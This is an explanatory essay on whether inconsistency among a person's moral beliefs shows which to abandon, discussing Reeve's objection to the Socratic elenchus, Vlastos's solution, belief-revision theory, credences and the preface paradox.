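# Can inconsistency among a person's moral beliefs tell us which ones to give up? Reflective equilibrium and Reeve's objection

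## What is Reeve's objection, and where does it come from?

People often hold moral beliefs that cannot all be true, which philosophers call an inconsistent set. For example, someone may believe that people should always return what they borrow, and also that they should not return a borrowed weapon to an owner who has gone mad. At least one belief in an inconsistent set must be false, but it is harder to tell whether the inconsistency can help a person find out which one. Two methods in moral philosophy depend on whether it can. One is the method of questioning that Plato attributes to his teacher Socrates. The other is reflective equilibrium, the modern practice of adjusting one's moral judgements and principles to one another until they agree.

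C. D. C. Reeve, a translator and scholar of Plato, raised a short objection to the Socratic method in his introduction to Plato's *Republic* (2004). He argues that showing that a belief conflicts with a person's other beliefs refutes it only if we assume that some of those others are true, and that there seems to be little reason to assume this. This report calls the argument "Reeve's objection", which is not an established name. Gregory Vlastos, whose work on Socrates set the terms of the later debate, had already raised the first of these points, the logical one, in 1983.

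### The elenchus and moral truth

In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates asks what particular virtues are, such as piety in the *Euthyphro*, courage in the *Laches*, and temperance in the *Charmides*. The person he is questioning offers a definition. Socrates draws out that person's opinions on related matters, shows that the definition conflicts with them, and treats the definition as refuted. Scholars call this method the elenchus, from a Greek verb meaning to examine or refute.

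Socrates usually insists that people answer with what they really think. The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, finds this surprising, because we can test propositions for consistency whether or not anyone believes them. Because the answers must be sincere, the elenchus tests a person as well as a thesis, and its premises come from whatever that person happens to believe.

How much this matters depends on what moral truth is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of those claims are true. The stronger version relevant to Socrates adds that the facts don't depend on what anyone believes about them. Constructivists deny that independence. According to the encyclopedia's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), they think that if there are truths about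 what we ought to do, those truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions.

Reeve reads Socrates as a realist who thinks the true virtues are the same for everyone everywhere. He contrasts Socrates with the sophists, paid teachers, most of whom thought moral values rest on convention. Before raising his objection, Reeve sees a problem in this contrast. People in different cultures have different beliefs about the virtues, so it is unclear how a method that works only from such beliefs could reach a truth that does not vary with culture.

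### The refutation of Polemarchus

Reeve's example comes from Book 1 of the *Republic*, where Socrates asks what justice is. Polemarchus, who takes over the discussion from his father, Cephalus, cites the poet Simonides's claim that it is just to give each person what one owes him (331e, in the standard numbering of Plato's text). Under questioning, he explains that we owe our friends something good and our enemies something bad, so justice is benefiting friends and harming enemies. McAleer (2020) points out in *Plato's Republic* that this view was common sense to Polemarchus's contemporaries.

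Socrates attacks this definition three times. He first gets Polemarchus to treat justice as a craft, like medicine or navigation, with its own field of usefulness. Polemarchus suggests partnerships, then money matters, and finally the safekeeping of money that nobody is using. But this would make justice useful only when things are not in use. Socrates adds that whoever is cleverest at guarding something is also cleverest at stealing it, so the just person would be a kind of thief. Polemarchus rejects that conclusion but cannot see where he went wrong. He says he no longer knows what he meant, yet he still believes that justice is benefiting friends and harming enemies (334b). McAleer notes that he could have denied that justice is a craft. A doctor can use medicine to heal or to poison, whereas a virtue does not seem to be neutral in that way.

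The next attack concerns who counts as a friend. Polemarchus says that people love those they consider good. Socrates replies that people make mistakes about this, so some of them have good people as enemies, and the definition would make it just for them to harm people who do no injustice. This time Polemarchus admits that his account seems bad, and he repairs it by defining a friend as someone who both seems good and is good, and an enemy as someone who both seems bad and is bad. He keeps the definition in an amended form, on which it is just to treat a friend well if he is good and to harm an enemy if he is bad.

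The last attack (335b–e) is the one that persuades him. Socrates asks whether a just man should harm anyone at all, and Polemarchus says that of course he should harm bad people who are his enemies. Socrates then asks about animals. Harm a horse and it becomes worse with respect to the virtue that makes horses good; the same goes for dogs. Polemarchus agrees that human beings are no different, and that justice is human virtue, so harming people must make them more unjust. But musicians cannot use music to make people unmusical, and he agrees that just people cannot use justice to make people unjust. By the end he has accepted four things:

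- A just person acts justly in harming enemies who are bad.
- Harming a human being makes him worse with respect to human virtue.
- Human virtue is justice.
- A just person cannot, by acting justly, make anyone unjust.

These cannot all be true if just people ever harm their bad enemies. Socrates concludes that the saying about friends and enemies is false and that "it is never just to harm anyone". Polemarchus agrees, and offers to be his partner in battle against anyone who defends the saying.

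Polemarchus could have rejected one of the other beliefs instead. He might have answered that robbing an enemy harms the enemy whatever it does to his character, which denies the second belief. McAleer notes that the next speaker, Thrasymachus, will oppose the third. McAleer also questions the principle behind the fourth, that a thing cannot by exercising its virtue deprive something else of that virtue, because sharp knives go dull with use. Polemarchus meets three contradictions in a few pages and handles each differently. He keeps the definition without knowing how to defend it, then amends it, then gives it up. Logic did not require him to treat the three cases differently. He did so because he found the other beliefs more convincing in some cases than in others.

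### Reeve's argument

Reeve's introduction to Plato deals with this episode in a few sentences on page xiii. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Socrates shows that Polemarchus' definition is inconsistent with other beliefs that Polemarchus sincerely holds and is unwilling to abandon.
2. On that basis the discussants treat the definition as refuted.
3. But "inconsistency with false beliefs is no guarantee of falsehood".
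4. So Socrates must be presupposing that some of Polemarchus' sincerely held ethical beliefs are true.
5. There "seems to be little reason to accept this presupposition".
6. So there seems to be little reason to accept that Socrates has refuted the definition.

Reeve does not state the sixth step, but the argument clearly leads to it. We can call the assumption in step 4 the truth presupposition.

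The argument rests on two different claims. Step 3 is a point of logic, and it holds for beliefs on any subject. A child who knows that whales are mammals may also believe that all mammals live on land and that whales live in the sea. Her belief that whales are mammals conflicts with the other two taken together. If conflict were enough to refute a belief, she would have to give up a true belief to keep a false one. How firmly she holds the false belief makes no difference. Likewise, Polemarchus' unwillingness to abandon his other beliefs explains why he gave up the definition instead, but it doesn't show that the definition was false.

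Step 5 is a claim about evidence, and someone could accept the logic and still dispute it. Reeve says that we lack a good reason to suppose that some of Polemarchus' moral beliefs are true. He does not say that they are false, or even probably false. A reply would have to supply such a reason, for example that people are generally reliable about morality, that these particular premises are obvious, or that they have survived much earlier questioning.

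The logical claim has a long history. Socrates comes close to it in another dialogue, the *Protagoras*, when he shows the sophist Protagoras that two of his statements clash and asks, "Then which statement are we to give up?" Potter (1993), in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, quotes the passage and observes that Socrates goes on to reject one of the two anyway. Potter also quotes the scholar Richard Robinson, whose book on Plato first appeared in 1941, as saying that the elenchus shows you that you are wrong but not why.

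Vlastos gave the difficulty its standard form in his 1983 article "The Socratic Elenchus". According to *Socratic Philosophizing* (2012), a survey of the scholarship, he called the premises from which Socrates argues "logically unsecured" because nothing in the argument gives anyone a reason to accept them. Vlastos used the phrase "*the* problem of the Socratic elenchus" for the question of how Socrates can claim to have proved a thesis false when he has proved only that it is inconsistent with those premises. His proposed solution credits Socrates with further assumptions about what people believe. John Cooper agrees about the logic in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998). He says that when someone contradicts himself, at least one of the things he has said is false, and possibly all of them are, but the contradiction alone does not show which. Step 3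 is therefore common ground, but Reeve emphasizes step 5 and a reason for it that he finds in the *Republic*.

### How much must Socrates presuppose?

Reeve words the truth presupposition modestly, as the claim that *some* of Polemarchus' ethical beliefs are true, but Socrates needs more than that. He might be assuming any of at least three things, which differ considerably in what they would allow him to conclude.

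- Some of the person's moral beliefs are true.
- The particular premises used against him are true.
- Those premises are likelier to be true than the belief under attack.

Suppose that some of Polemarchus' moral beliefs are true. These might be beliefs that play no part in the final argument, such as his view that one should not return a weapon to a madman. They might be two of the three premises, with the third being false. They might even include the definition, which is itself one of his sincerely held moral beliefs. If exactly one of the four beliefs in the list above is false, the assumption holds whichever one it is, so we cannot use it to decide which belief to drop. Reeve probably has the premises in mind, since his reason for step 4 concerns the beliefs with which the definition conflicts. Even so, it is not enough for some of the premises to be true, because the argument fails to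 refute the definition if even one of them is false.

If all the premises are true, the definition is false and Socrates has refuted it. Like any sound argument, the refutation depends on the premises being true, not on Polemarchus believing them. His belief explains why he in particular ought to be troubled, but anyone who wants to know whether the definition is false still needs a reason to accept each premise.

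According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, many commentators have defended Socrates by suggesting that he uses premises he thinks true, or at least more likely to be true than the thesis they contradict. This comparative assumption could mean that *each* premise is likelier than the definition, or that the premises *taken together* are. Suppose again that exactly one of the four beliefs is false, and that the chance of its being the definition is 28%, against 24% for each premise. Each premise then has a 76% chance of being true, and the definition has a 72% chance. The definition is the least likely of the four to be true, so someone forced to drop one belief should drop that one. But it is still much more likely true than false, so Socrates would not be justified in announcing that it is untrue.

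The reading on which the premises together are likelier than the definition does support Socrates' verdict. Since the four beliefs cannot all be true, the probability that the definition is true and the probability that all three premises are true add up to at most 1. If the premises together are more probable than the definition, the definition's probability must therefore be less than one half. In the example, the premises fall far short of meeting this condition, since the chance that all three are true is only 28%. Socrates thus needs an assumption much weaker than certainty about his premises but much stronger than the one Reeve states. Reeve's doubt about evidence applies to this stronger assumption too, because someone has to explain why these premises deserve so much more confidence than the definition.

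### Thrasymachus and the end of the elenchus

Reeve bases his doubt on the argument of Thrasymachus, who speaks next. Thrasymachus argues that the rulers of every society control education and law, and use them to instil ideas of justice that serve their own interests. If he is right, the beliefs Socrates appeals to are products of ideology, and conflict with them is no evidence against any thesis about justice.

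Reeve thinks Plato recognized the force of this objection, and that this is why he has Socrates abandon the elenchus after Book 1 and build a positive theory of justice instead. The method clearly changes, but scholars disagree about why. In *Philosopher-Kings* (2006, first published in 1988), Reeve also points out that Plato later restricts this kind of argument to mature adults who have mastered the mathematical sciences, so Socrates breaks that later rule in Book 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* gives a simpler explanation, that Book 1 has cast doubt on the widely accepted accounts of justice, so Socrates can no longer start from one of them.

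Roslyn Weiss denies that Plato is disowning the earlier method. In *Appreciating Republic 1* (2025) she points out that Socrates says in Book 2 that he thought he had already shown Thrasymachus that justice is better than injustice (368b), an odd remark for Plato to give him if he wanted readers to see that Socrates had failed. She also reads the nine remaining books as one long refutation of Thrasymachus' view as Plato's brother Glaucon revises it. Her case weakens Reeve's account of why the *Republic* changes course, but not the objection itself, since the logical point and the doubt about Polemarchus' premises do not depend on what Plato thought of them.

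## What does a contradiction prove by itself?

Reeve's logical point holds for any inconsistent set, and a modern example shows it more cleanly than Polemarchus' four beliefs do. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked his readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that they should wade in, although it will ruin their clothes. Singer argued that people in rich countries are in much the same position with respect to children dying far away. His argument makes trouble for anyone who holds these three beliefs:

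- (A) You must save a drowning child at the cost of your shoes.
- (B) Nothing that distinguishes a distant dying child from a near one matters morally.
- (C) You may buy a luxury with money that would save a distant child.

Suppose the luxury costs about as much as the shoes. According to A, the price of a pair of shoes does not excuse you from saving the child in front of you. If B is also true, it does not excuse you from saving the distant child either. You must then spend the money on the distant child, so you may not spend it on the luxury, and C is false.

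But a person can keep any two of these beliefs by giving up the third. Someone who keeps A and B gives up C, and accepts Singer's conclusion that buying the luxury is wrong. Someone who keeps A and C must say that some difference between the two children does matter, perhaps that you are the only one who can reach the child in the pond. Someone who keeps B and C must say that you may walk past the pond. Few people would choose that, but it involves no contradiction. Giving up two or all three beliefs would also restore consistency, but these three repairs are minimal because each gives up only one.

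Any two of the three beliefs can serve as premises in a valid argument against the third. Singer argues from A and B against C, the belief that ordinary spending is permissible. A critic who is sure of C can argue from A and C against B, and this argument is just as valid as Singer's.

### Belief revision and entrenchment

Logicians and computer scientists have developed a theory of how to choose between such repairs. Gärdenfors (1992) introduces it in *Belief Revision* with a database of four claims: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. Then someone looks in the trap and sees that the bird is black. At least one of the four claims has to go. If we give up the one about European swans, we still have to decide whether to keep the weaker claim that all of them except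 this one are white. Likewise, someone who gives up B still has to decide which differences between the children matter, and how much.

The standard theory of belief revision comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's 1985 paper *On the logic of theory change*. Its central operation is contraction, which removes a sentence from a set of beliefs, along with enough others that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, we first list the largest subsets of the beliefs that don't imply the unwanted sentence. A "selection function" then picks the best of these subsets, and we keep only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

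We can repair an inconsistent set by treating the contradiction itself as the sentence to remove. With A, B and C, the largest consistent subsets are the three pairs, and we keep only the beliefs shared by every pair the selection function picks. If it picks only the pair A and B, we lose C. If it picks both A and B and A and C, we keep only A. If we don't favour any of the beliefs, it picks all three pairs, which have no belief in common, so we lose all three beliefs.

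We also have to apply the operation to the beliefs the person holds in their own right, not to everything that follows from them. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so A, B and C together have the same consequences as any other inconsistent set. We therefore can't work out from these consequences which beliefs produced the contradiction.

The theory doesn't determine which subset is best. Gärdenfors proposed that we rank beliefs by their "epistemic entrenchment" and give up the least entrenched first. One belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. A law of nature, for example, should usually rank above a report of a single fact, because it explains more. One of his rules for any such ranking is that if one belief implies another, the second must be at least as entrenched as the first. But none of A, B and C implies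 another, so this rule doesn't determine how to rank them. Contraction by entrenchment is also provably equivalent to contraction by a selection function that follows a transitive preference. Any orderly way of choosing what to keep therefore corresponds to some entrenchment ranking, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one ranking to another.

If we applied Gärdenfors's advice about laws of nature to the example, we would give up B last, because it is the most general of the three beliefs and does the most to explain other moral judgements. But most people are surer of A than of B, so if they ranked their beliefs by certainty, they would protect A first. Neither standard comes from logic. Usefulness also differs from truth, since a false principle can organize many judgements.

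The order in which someone acquired the beliefs does not settle which to give up. When new information arrives, the theory's usual rule is to keep it and give up older sentences that conflict with it. That is reasonable for the swan, because someone has looked in the trap, but nobody has made a new observation in the case of A, B and C. If we always kept the latest belief, Socrates would win nearly every argument, because the people he questions state their definitions before they agree to his premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes variants of the theory that weigh new sentences against old ones without automatically favouring the new, but these also need a ranking.

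### How much confidence has to go

So far we have treated belief as all or nothing. But people are usually more confident of some beliefs than of others, and we can represent their confidence in each by a credence, a number from 0 to 1. We can define the degree of disbelief as 1 minus the credence, so someone with a credence of 0.95 in A disbelieves A to degree 0.05.

A contradiction proves that the degrees of disbelief in the inconsistent statements must add up to at least 1. This follows because the improbability that several statements are all true is never more than the sum of their separate improbabilities. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, traces this rule to George Boole in 1854 and Ernest Adams in 1966. Since A, B and C cannot all be true, the improbability that they are all true is 1, so their separate improbabilities must add up to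 at least 1.

Suppose someone's credences in A, B and C are 0.95, 0.7 and 0.6. Her degrees of disbelief are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to only 0.75. She is therefore too confident overall and needs at least 0.25 more doubt. She could satisfy the rule equally well by lowering only her credence in C to 0.35, only her credence in B to 0.45, or only her credence in A to 0.7.

One natural way to share out the doubt is to suppose that she treated the three beliefs as independent, having never compared them. The chance that all three are true would then be 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.399. When she notices that they cannot all be true, she rules out that possibility and rescales the remaining probability of 0.601 to add up to 1. The possibilities in which A is true originally had a total probability of 0.95, and she has ruled out 0.399 of that, so her new credence in A is (0.95 − 0.399) / 0.601,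 or about 0.92. The same calculation gives 0.50 for B and 0.33 for C. The table compares her with someone who starts with a credence of 0.8 in each belief.

| Belief | Uneven start | After ruling out all three | Even start | After ruling out all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Both people have discovered the same contradiction, but only the one who started out more confident in some of the conflicting beliefs than in others now has a fairly clear candidate for rejection. The difference comes entirely from how confident they already were in each belief.

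The uneven starter's disbelief in A rises from 0.05 to 0.083, in B from 0.30 to 0.50, and in C from 0.40 to 0.67. All three grow by the same factor, about 1.66. Ruling out the case where all three beliefs are true removes none of the possibilities in which A is false, so those possibilities make up a larger share of what remains. The same is true of B and C, and the share grows by the same factor for each. She therefore still disbelieves C eight times as much as A, as she did beforehand.

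This result does not depend on the simplifying assumption that the beliefs are independent. Given her starting credences, the chance she gave to all three being true could have been anything from 0.25 to 0.6, depending on how she thought they were connected. Across that range, her credence in A ends up between about 0.88 and 0.93, and her credence in C between 0 and 0.47. The amounts vary, but A is always the most credible of the three and C the least.

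Even the uneven starter is more likely than not to end up with the wrong set of beliefs if she drops only C, although that is her best single repair. If we treat her three beliefs as independent, the chance that only C is false is about 44%. There is a 28% chance that only B is false, a 3% chance that only A is, and a 24% chance that more than one is. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether she was right to be so confident of A to begin with.

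### Does anything have to be dropped at all?

The even starter finishes with a credence of 0.59 in each belief, so she still thinks each is more likely true than false. If that is enough for belief, she can keep believing all three while knowing that at least one is false. This looks sensible in some cases, though it sounds absurd.

The preface paradox is the best-known example of inconsistent beliefs that each seem reasonable. David Makinson had noticed an apology for remaining errors in the preface of a mathematics textbook. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagines a writer who believes each of the many statements in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one statement in the new one is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet he seems to have good reason for each of them.

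The credence rule shows how this is possible. Suppose the book makes 300 independent statements and the writer gives each a credence of 0.99. His degrees of disbelief in them add up to 3, above the required minimum of 1. The chance that all 300 are true is about 5%, so he should be about 95% confident that the book contains an error. His credences are coherent even though his beliefs are inconsistent.

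In 1965 Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the writer's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the writer would have to change his beliefs to have a rational set. By 2012 he was more willing to leave the set alone. The writer could stop believing that the book contains errors, but that would ignore his experience. He could delete statements until he was sure no errors remained, but the book would be very slim. Or he could keep checking every statement, which is right only until the effort becomes unbearable. Makinson concludes that we may tolerate a known inconsistency when it arises only from a large number of beliefs together and removing it would be very burdensome.

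Littlejohn, in *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?*, goes further and argues that such a set can be fully rational. In his example, you receive a hundred letters, each from a trusted relative and each reporting a different person's death. You are 95% confident in each letter, so you expect about five to be wrong. Unless we are sceptics, we have to allow that you may believe all hundred. Then a reliable source tells you that exactly one letter is mistaken. Your beliefs are now inconsistent with something you know, but the expected number of errors has fallen from five to one, and your confidence in each letter should rise to 99%. Littlejohn thinks it would be very odd if this good news obliged you to give up beliefs you were entitled to before.

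Littlejohn also answers Martin Smith, who defends consistency by comparing belief to criminal conviction. In Smith's example, a hundred people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that one of them paid. Smith says that convicting all hundred would be tantamount to deliberately convicting an innocent person. Littlejohn considers the parallel claim that believing all hundred letters would amount to deliberately believing a falsehood. He replies that knowing a particular belief to be false is very different from knowing that there is a false one among the hundred. He thinks we should assess beliefs one at a time, and that learning the set contains a falsehood matters only if it changes how likely each belief is to be true.

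Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s provided much of the framework for belief revision, took nearly the opposite view. He called an inconsistent set of full beliefs "epistemic hell", because it is useless as a basis for inquiry or deliberation. A full belief is one that a person treats as settled beyond doubt. The credence calculation gives Levi some support. If someone starts with a credence of 1 in each of A, B and C, her credence that all three are true is also 1. Ruling that out leaves no possibility to which she gives any credence, so the formula for her new credences becomes zero divided by zero. She cannot use her credences to resolve the inconsistency, because she has no doubts to increase. Levi accepted that relying on our senses and on other people commonly leads to inconsistency, which makes it hard to explain how we could rationally enter this state and then leave it.

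Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate the two kinds of belief. The writer of the preface doesn't regard each of his 300 statements as beyond doubt, whereas Levi's full believer regards everything he fully believes that way. Littlejohn has a third kind in mind, the state that makes grief or blame appropriate. He thinks this state takes more than a high probability but still leaves room for error.

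None of this helps someone who believes A, B and C very much. Inconsistency among a hundred beliefs requires an average disbelief of only 0.01 in each, but among three it requires a third, so nobody can reasonably have an average credence above two thirds in A, B and C. Even if we assess beliefs one at a time, as Littlejohn does, learning that one of three is false gives us a serious reason to doubt each of them.

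Denying that we must combine our beliefs does not help much either. Henry Kyburg, who devised a similar paradox about lottery tickets, argued that a person can rationally accept two statements without accepting their conjunction, and Singer's argument requires us to combine A and B. But combining only two statements lowers our confidence little. If the uneven starter keeps her credences of 0.95 in A and 0.7 in B, the chance that both are true is at least 0.65, so her credence in C can be at most 0.35. By contrast, the chance that all 300 statements in the book are true can be very small, although each is nearly certain.

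Inconsistencies also differ in practical importance. Johnston (2022), who defends some inconsistent beliefs in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, gives the example of picking up conflicting ideas about welding from a lecture. If you will never weld anything, sorting them out is a waste of effort. But some inconsistencies have to be resolved before a person can make a decision. Someone standing in a shop with money that would save a child has to decide whether to buy a luxury, and A and B together give the opposite answer from C about whether she may.

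### Contradictory beliefs and conflicting duties

Moral judgements can conflict without contradicting each other. Suppose two children are drowning and you can reach only one. You may think that you ought to save the first and that you ought to save the second, although you cannot save both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains, these two judgements do not contradict each other. The judgement "you ought to save the first child" is contradicted by "it is not the case that you ought to save the first child", which you do not believe.

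Bernard Williams made the distinction in his essay *Ethical consistency* (1965), which compares conflicts of duty with conflicts of belief and of desire. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter before a goddess will let his fleet sail for Troy. He seems to be both obliged to kill her and obliged not to. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) explains how Williams redescribes the case. As a commander, Agamemnon ought to further the expedition, and as a father, he ought not to kill his child. If the goddess had not delayed the fleet, he could have done both. The duties are logically compatible but conflict because of his situation.

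Ruth Marcus turned this idea into a definition in 1980. A set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. "Keep your promises" and "prevent serious harm" are consistent by this definition, even though they often conflict in the actual world.

A dilemma yields a contradiction only if we add other principles, and the most discussed argument adds two. The first is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The second, which Williams called agglomeration, is that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. Agglomeration implies that you ought to save both drowning children. But you can't save both, so by the first principle it is not the case that you ought to.

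Three more claims are jointly inconsistent: there are real dilemmas, "ought" implies "can", and duties agglomerate. Williams gave up agglomeration, some others gave up "ought" implies "can", and opponents of dilemmas say that your only duty is to save one child or the other. Beirlaen objects that giving up agglomeration blocks inferences we want to make. Suppose that Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do alternative service, and that as a pacifist he ought not to fight. We want to conclude that he ought to do alternative service, but the usual logic of "ought" does not let us do so without agglomeration. Beirlaen would therefore keep agglomeration for cases where a person can do both things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another argument against dilemmas, which relies on principles that are harder to give up, such as the principle that no act is both obligatory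 and forbidden.

Williams also argued that you no longer hold a belief once you decide it is false, whereas if you act on one of two conflicting duties, you may still regret not having done the other. Marcus thought that guilt could be appropriate as well. Fives (2024) replies that Williams still needs to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

A, B and C are contradictory beliefs. A and B imply that you must not buy the luxury, and C is the belief that you may, which means it is false that you must not. No change in the situation could make both true. It would be different if you believed that you ought to give the money to save a distant child and also that you ought to spend it on a present you had promised your daughter. Both beliefs could be true, so you would have to decide what to do, but you would have no reason to give up either belief.

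It is not always obvious whether two moral beliefs contradict each other. In the case of the madman's weapon, the belief that people should always return what they borrow may be meant to cover every case, and then it does contradict the belief that the weapon should be kept. But it may only mean that borrowing creates a duty to return things, which a more serious duty can outweigh. A person who believes that can keep the weapon without having to retract anything.

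## Why did Socrates treat one of the conflicting beliefs as refuted?

When Socrates finds a contradiction, he usually concludes that the definition under discussion is the false belief. Scholars have spent four decades asking what justified that conclusion, and most of their answers are replies to Vlastos's 1983 article.

### Vlastos's solution

*Socratic Philosophizing* sets out the five steps into which Vlastos divided the standard elenchus:

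1. The other speaker states a moral belief, p, which Socrates thinks is false.
2. Socrates gets him to agree to some further premises, such as q and r.
3. Socrates argues from these premises, not for them.
4. He shows that the premises together entail that p is false, and the speaker agrees.
5. Socrates claims to have proved that p is false.

In the *Charmides*, for example, young Charmides suggests that sound-mindedness is restraint (p). He agrees that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing (q) and that restraint is not always a fine thing (r), so sound-mindedness cannot be restraint. Socrates supports r with examples in which quick, vigorous action is finer than slow, restrained action, so the third step does not quite fit this case. But the examples are further judgements that Charmides could reject. He could also have kept his definition by denying q, that sound-mindedness is always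 fine. Vlastos used the phrase "the problem of the elenchus" for the question of how Socrates gets from step 4 to step 5.

Vlastos's solution was that Socrates makes two assumptions, from which a third claim follows. Vlastos labelled the three claims A, B and C, but we can call them V1, V2 and V3 to distinguish them from the beliefs about the drowning child.

- V1: Anyone who has a false moral belief also has, at the same time, true beliefs that entail its negation.
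- V2: Socrates' moral beliefs are consistent.
- V3: Socrates' moral beliefs are all true.

Suppose Charmides gives up q to save his definition. If the definition is false, then by V1 he still has true beliefs that contradict it, so Socrates can start again from those. V3 counts against the definition more directly. Socrates accepts q and r himself, so if all his moral beliefs are true, q and r are true and the definition is false.

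The argument from V1 and V2 to V3 has a gap, which Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith found in 1984. If Socrates had a false moral belief, then by V1 he would also have true beliefs that entailed its negation. His beliefs would then be inconsistent, which V2 appears to rule out. But V2 covers only moral beliefs, and V1 does not say that the true beliefs have to be moral.

Suppose Socrates falsely believed that trainers may whip their horses. He might also believe, truly, that nobody may cause pain that does no good, and that whipping horses causes such pain. These two true beliefs entail that the first is false. But the belief about the effects of whipping is not a moral belief, and without it his two moral beliefs are consistent. So V1 and V2 could both hold even though V3 was false.

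Brickhouse and Smith considered several ways to repair the inference. We could require the true beliefs in V1 to be moral ones, but Socrates often relies on non-moral premises. We could extend V2 to everything Socrates believes, but he had not tested all his beliefs. Or we could extend V2 only to the non-moral beliefs he uses in his arguments, and adjust V1 to match. They thought it very unrealistic that the elenchus had made even this smaller set consistent. Ronald Polansky disagreed, because Socrates could say that his non-moral premises had never yet clashed with his moral beliefs. The inference can therefore be repaired, but only by assuming more about Socrates' consistency than Vlastos did.

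V1 is the harder assumption to defend. Vlastos thought that Socrates accepted it because it had proved true in his experience. But as both Kraut and Brickhouse and Smith objected, an elenchus reveals only that beliefs are inconsistent, so no number of elenchi could have shown Socrates which beliefs were true. In the *Charmides*, as in the drowning-child example, any two of the three beliefs contradict the third, whichever one is false. The conversation supports V1 only if Socrates already knows that q and r are true, and the same goes for all his other conversations. At most, his experience shows that people who disagree with him also hold beliefs that support his view.

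V1 also implies that people cannot lose certain true beliefs. Potter imagines someone who has a false belief and only one true belief that entails its negation. If that person gives up the true belief, the false one remains in a consistent set, which V1 rules out. Potter also points out that Socrates could not have relied on V2 when he began questioning people, since only the elenchus could have shown him that his beliefs were consistent.

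Vlastos soon gave up most of this solution. Richard Kraut criticized it in the same volume, and in his reply Vlastos conceded that only the *Gorgias* contains evidence for V1. There, Socrates warns Callicles that unless he refutes the claim that doing wrong and escaping punishment is the worst of evils, "Callicles himself will not agree with you, Callicles" (482b). Vlastos now called V1 Plato's "gift" to Socrates, and thought Plato had quickly realized that experience could never justify it. He said that in the earlier dialogues Socrates simply picks premises that seem very reasonable and that the other speaker is unlikely to withdraw.

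This concession leaves Vlastos with no special defence of the refutation of Polemarchus in the *Republic*. Even in the *Gorgias*, V1 is a stronger version of the truth presupposition, and it needs the kind of support that Reeve says is missing. *Socrates and Gregory Vlastos* objects that in the *Gorgias* Socrates has grounds for his moral beliefs besides the elenchus. If so, the support for his premises has to come from those grounds.

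### What could make the premises more credible?

Kraut thought there was no special problem to solve. Every argument has unargued premises, so having them cannot stop an argument from being a proof. Many of Socrates' premises are compelling at face value, such as that doing well and doing badly are opposites. According to Kraut, such beliefs need a defence only once someone gives a good reason to doubt them. He also took Socrates' confessions of perplexity to be sincere, which would make V2 false. But a person's inconsistency on one subject need not weaken his arguments about another. By 2002 Brickhouse and Smith had come to think that Kraut was basically right, and that Socrates argues as everyone does when they try to argue well, with no special method.

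Kraut's reply answers Reeve's objection when the premises are as obvious as Kraut's example. If we had to argue for every premise, nobody could refute anything. But Polemarchus accepts, by analogy with music and horsemanship, that just people cannot make others unjust by acting justly, and this is much less obvious. Thrasymachus soon offers a reason to doubt people's beliefs about justice, which is that rulers instil them. If that is a good reason, Socrates' premises need a defence by Kraut's own standard.

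Polansky suggested that Socrates argues from reputable opinions, meaning the opinions of most people or of the wise. Vlastos had rejected this idea partly because Socrates reaches conclusions that most people find absurd. Polansky replied that ordinary premises can have unusual consequences. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates uses them to lead the young orator Polus to conclude that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Vlastos had also noted that Socrates never describes his premises as generally accepted. But Socrates wants people to say what they themselves think, so it would not help to tell them what everyone else thinks. Xenophon, a follower of Socrates, reports that he argued from the most generally accepted opinions because he thought this was the safest way to argue.

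Polansky argued that the premises used against Polemarchus at 335b–c are reputable. But so was Polemarchus' definition, which his contemporaries took for granted. If Socrates' premises are reputable, that explains why people accept them, but it gives us a reason to think them true only if reputable moral opinions are usually true. Davidson notes that Aristotle thought we should treat widely shared and strongly held moral views as generally true, but Reeve says we have little reason to assume this.

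In 1991 Brickhouse and Smith proposed that repeated testing supports the premises. In their view, questioning shows people which of their beliefs they hold most deeply, and they give up the others. They recognized that if someone's deepest moral beliefs were wrong and the shallower ones right, the elenchus would make that person worse. But they thought Socrates had evidence that this does not happen, because people who began by opposing him always ended up accepting his views. He could also point to the coherence of his beliefs, the integrity of his life, the Delphic oracle, and the divine sign that sometimes warned him against doing things.

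If we leave the gods aside, surviving a test is evidence that a belief is true only if false beliefs are more likely to fail than true ones. But each test compares the belief with the speaker's other beliefs, and if those are mostly false, true beliefs will tend to fail and false ones to survive. Socrates questioned mainly free Greek men, so an error they all shared could have survived every conversation he had. Potter likewise observes that some false beliefs may be very stubborn. The proposal therefore answers Reeve's objection only for someone who already accepts something like the truth presupposition.

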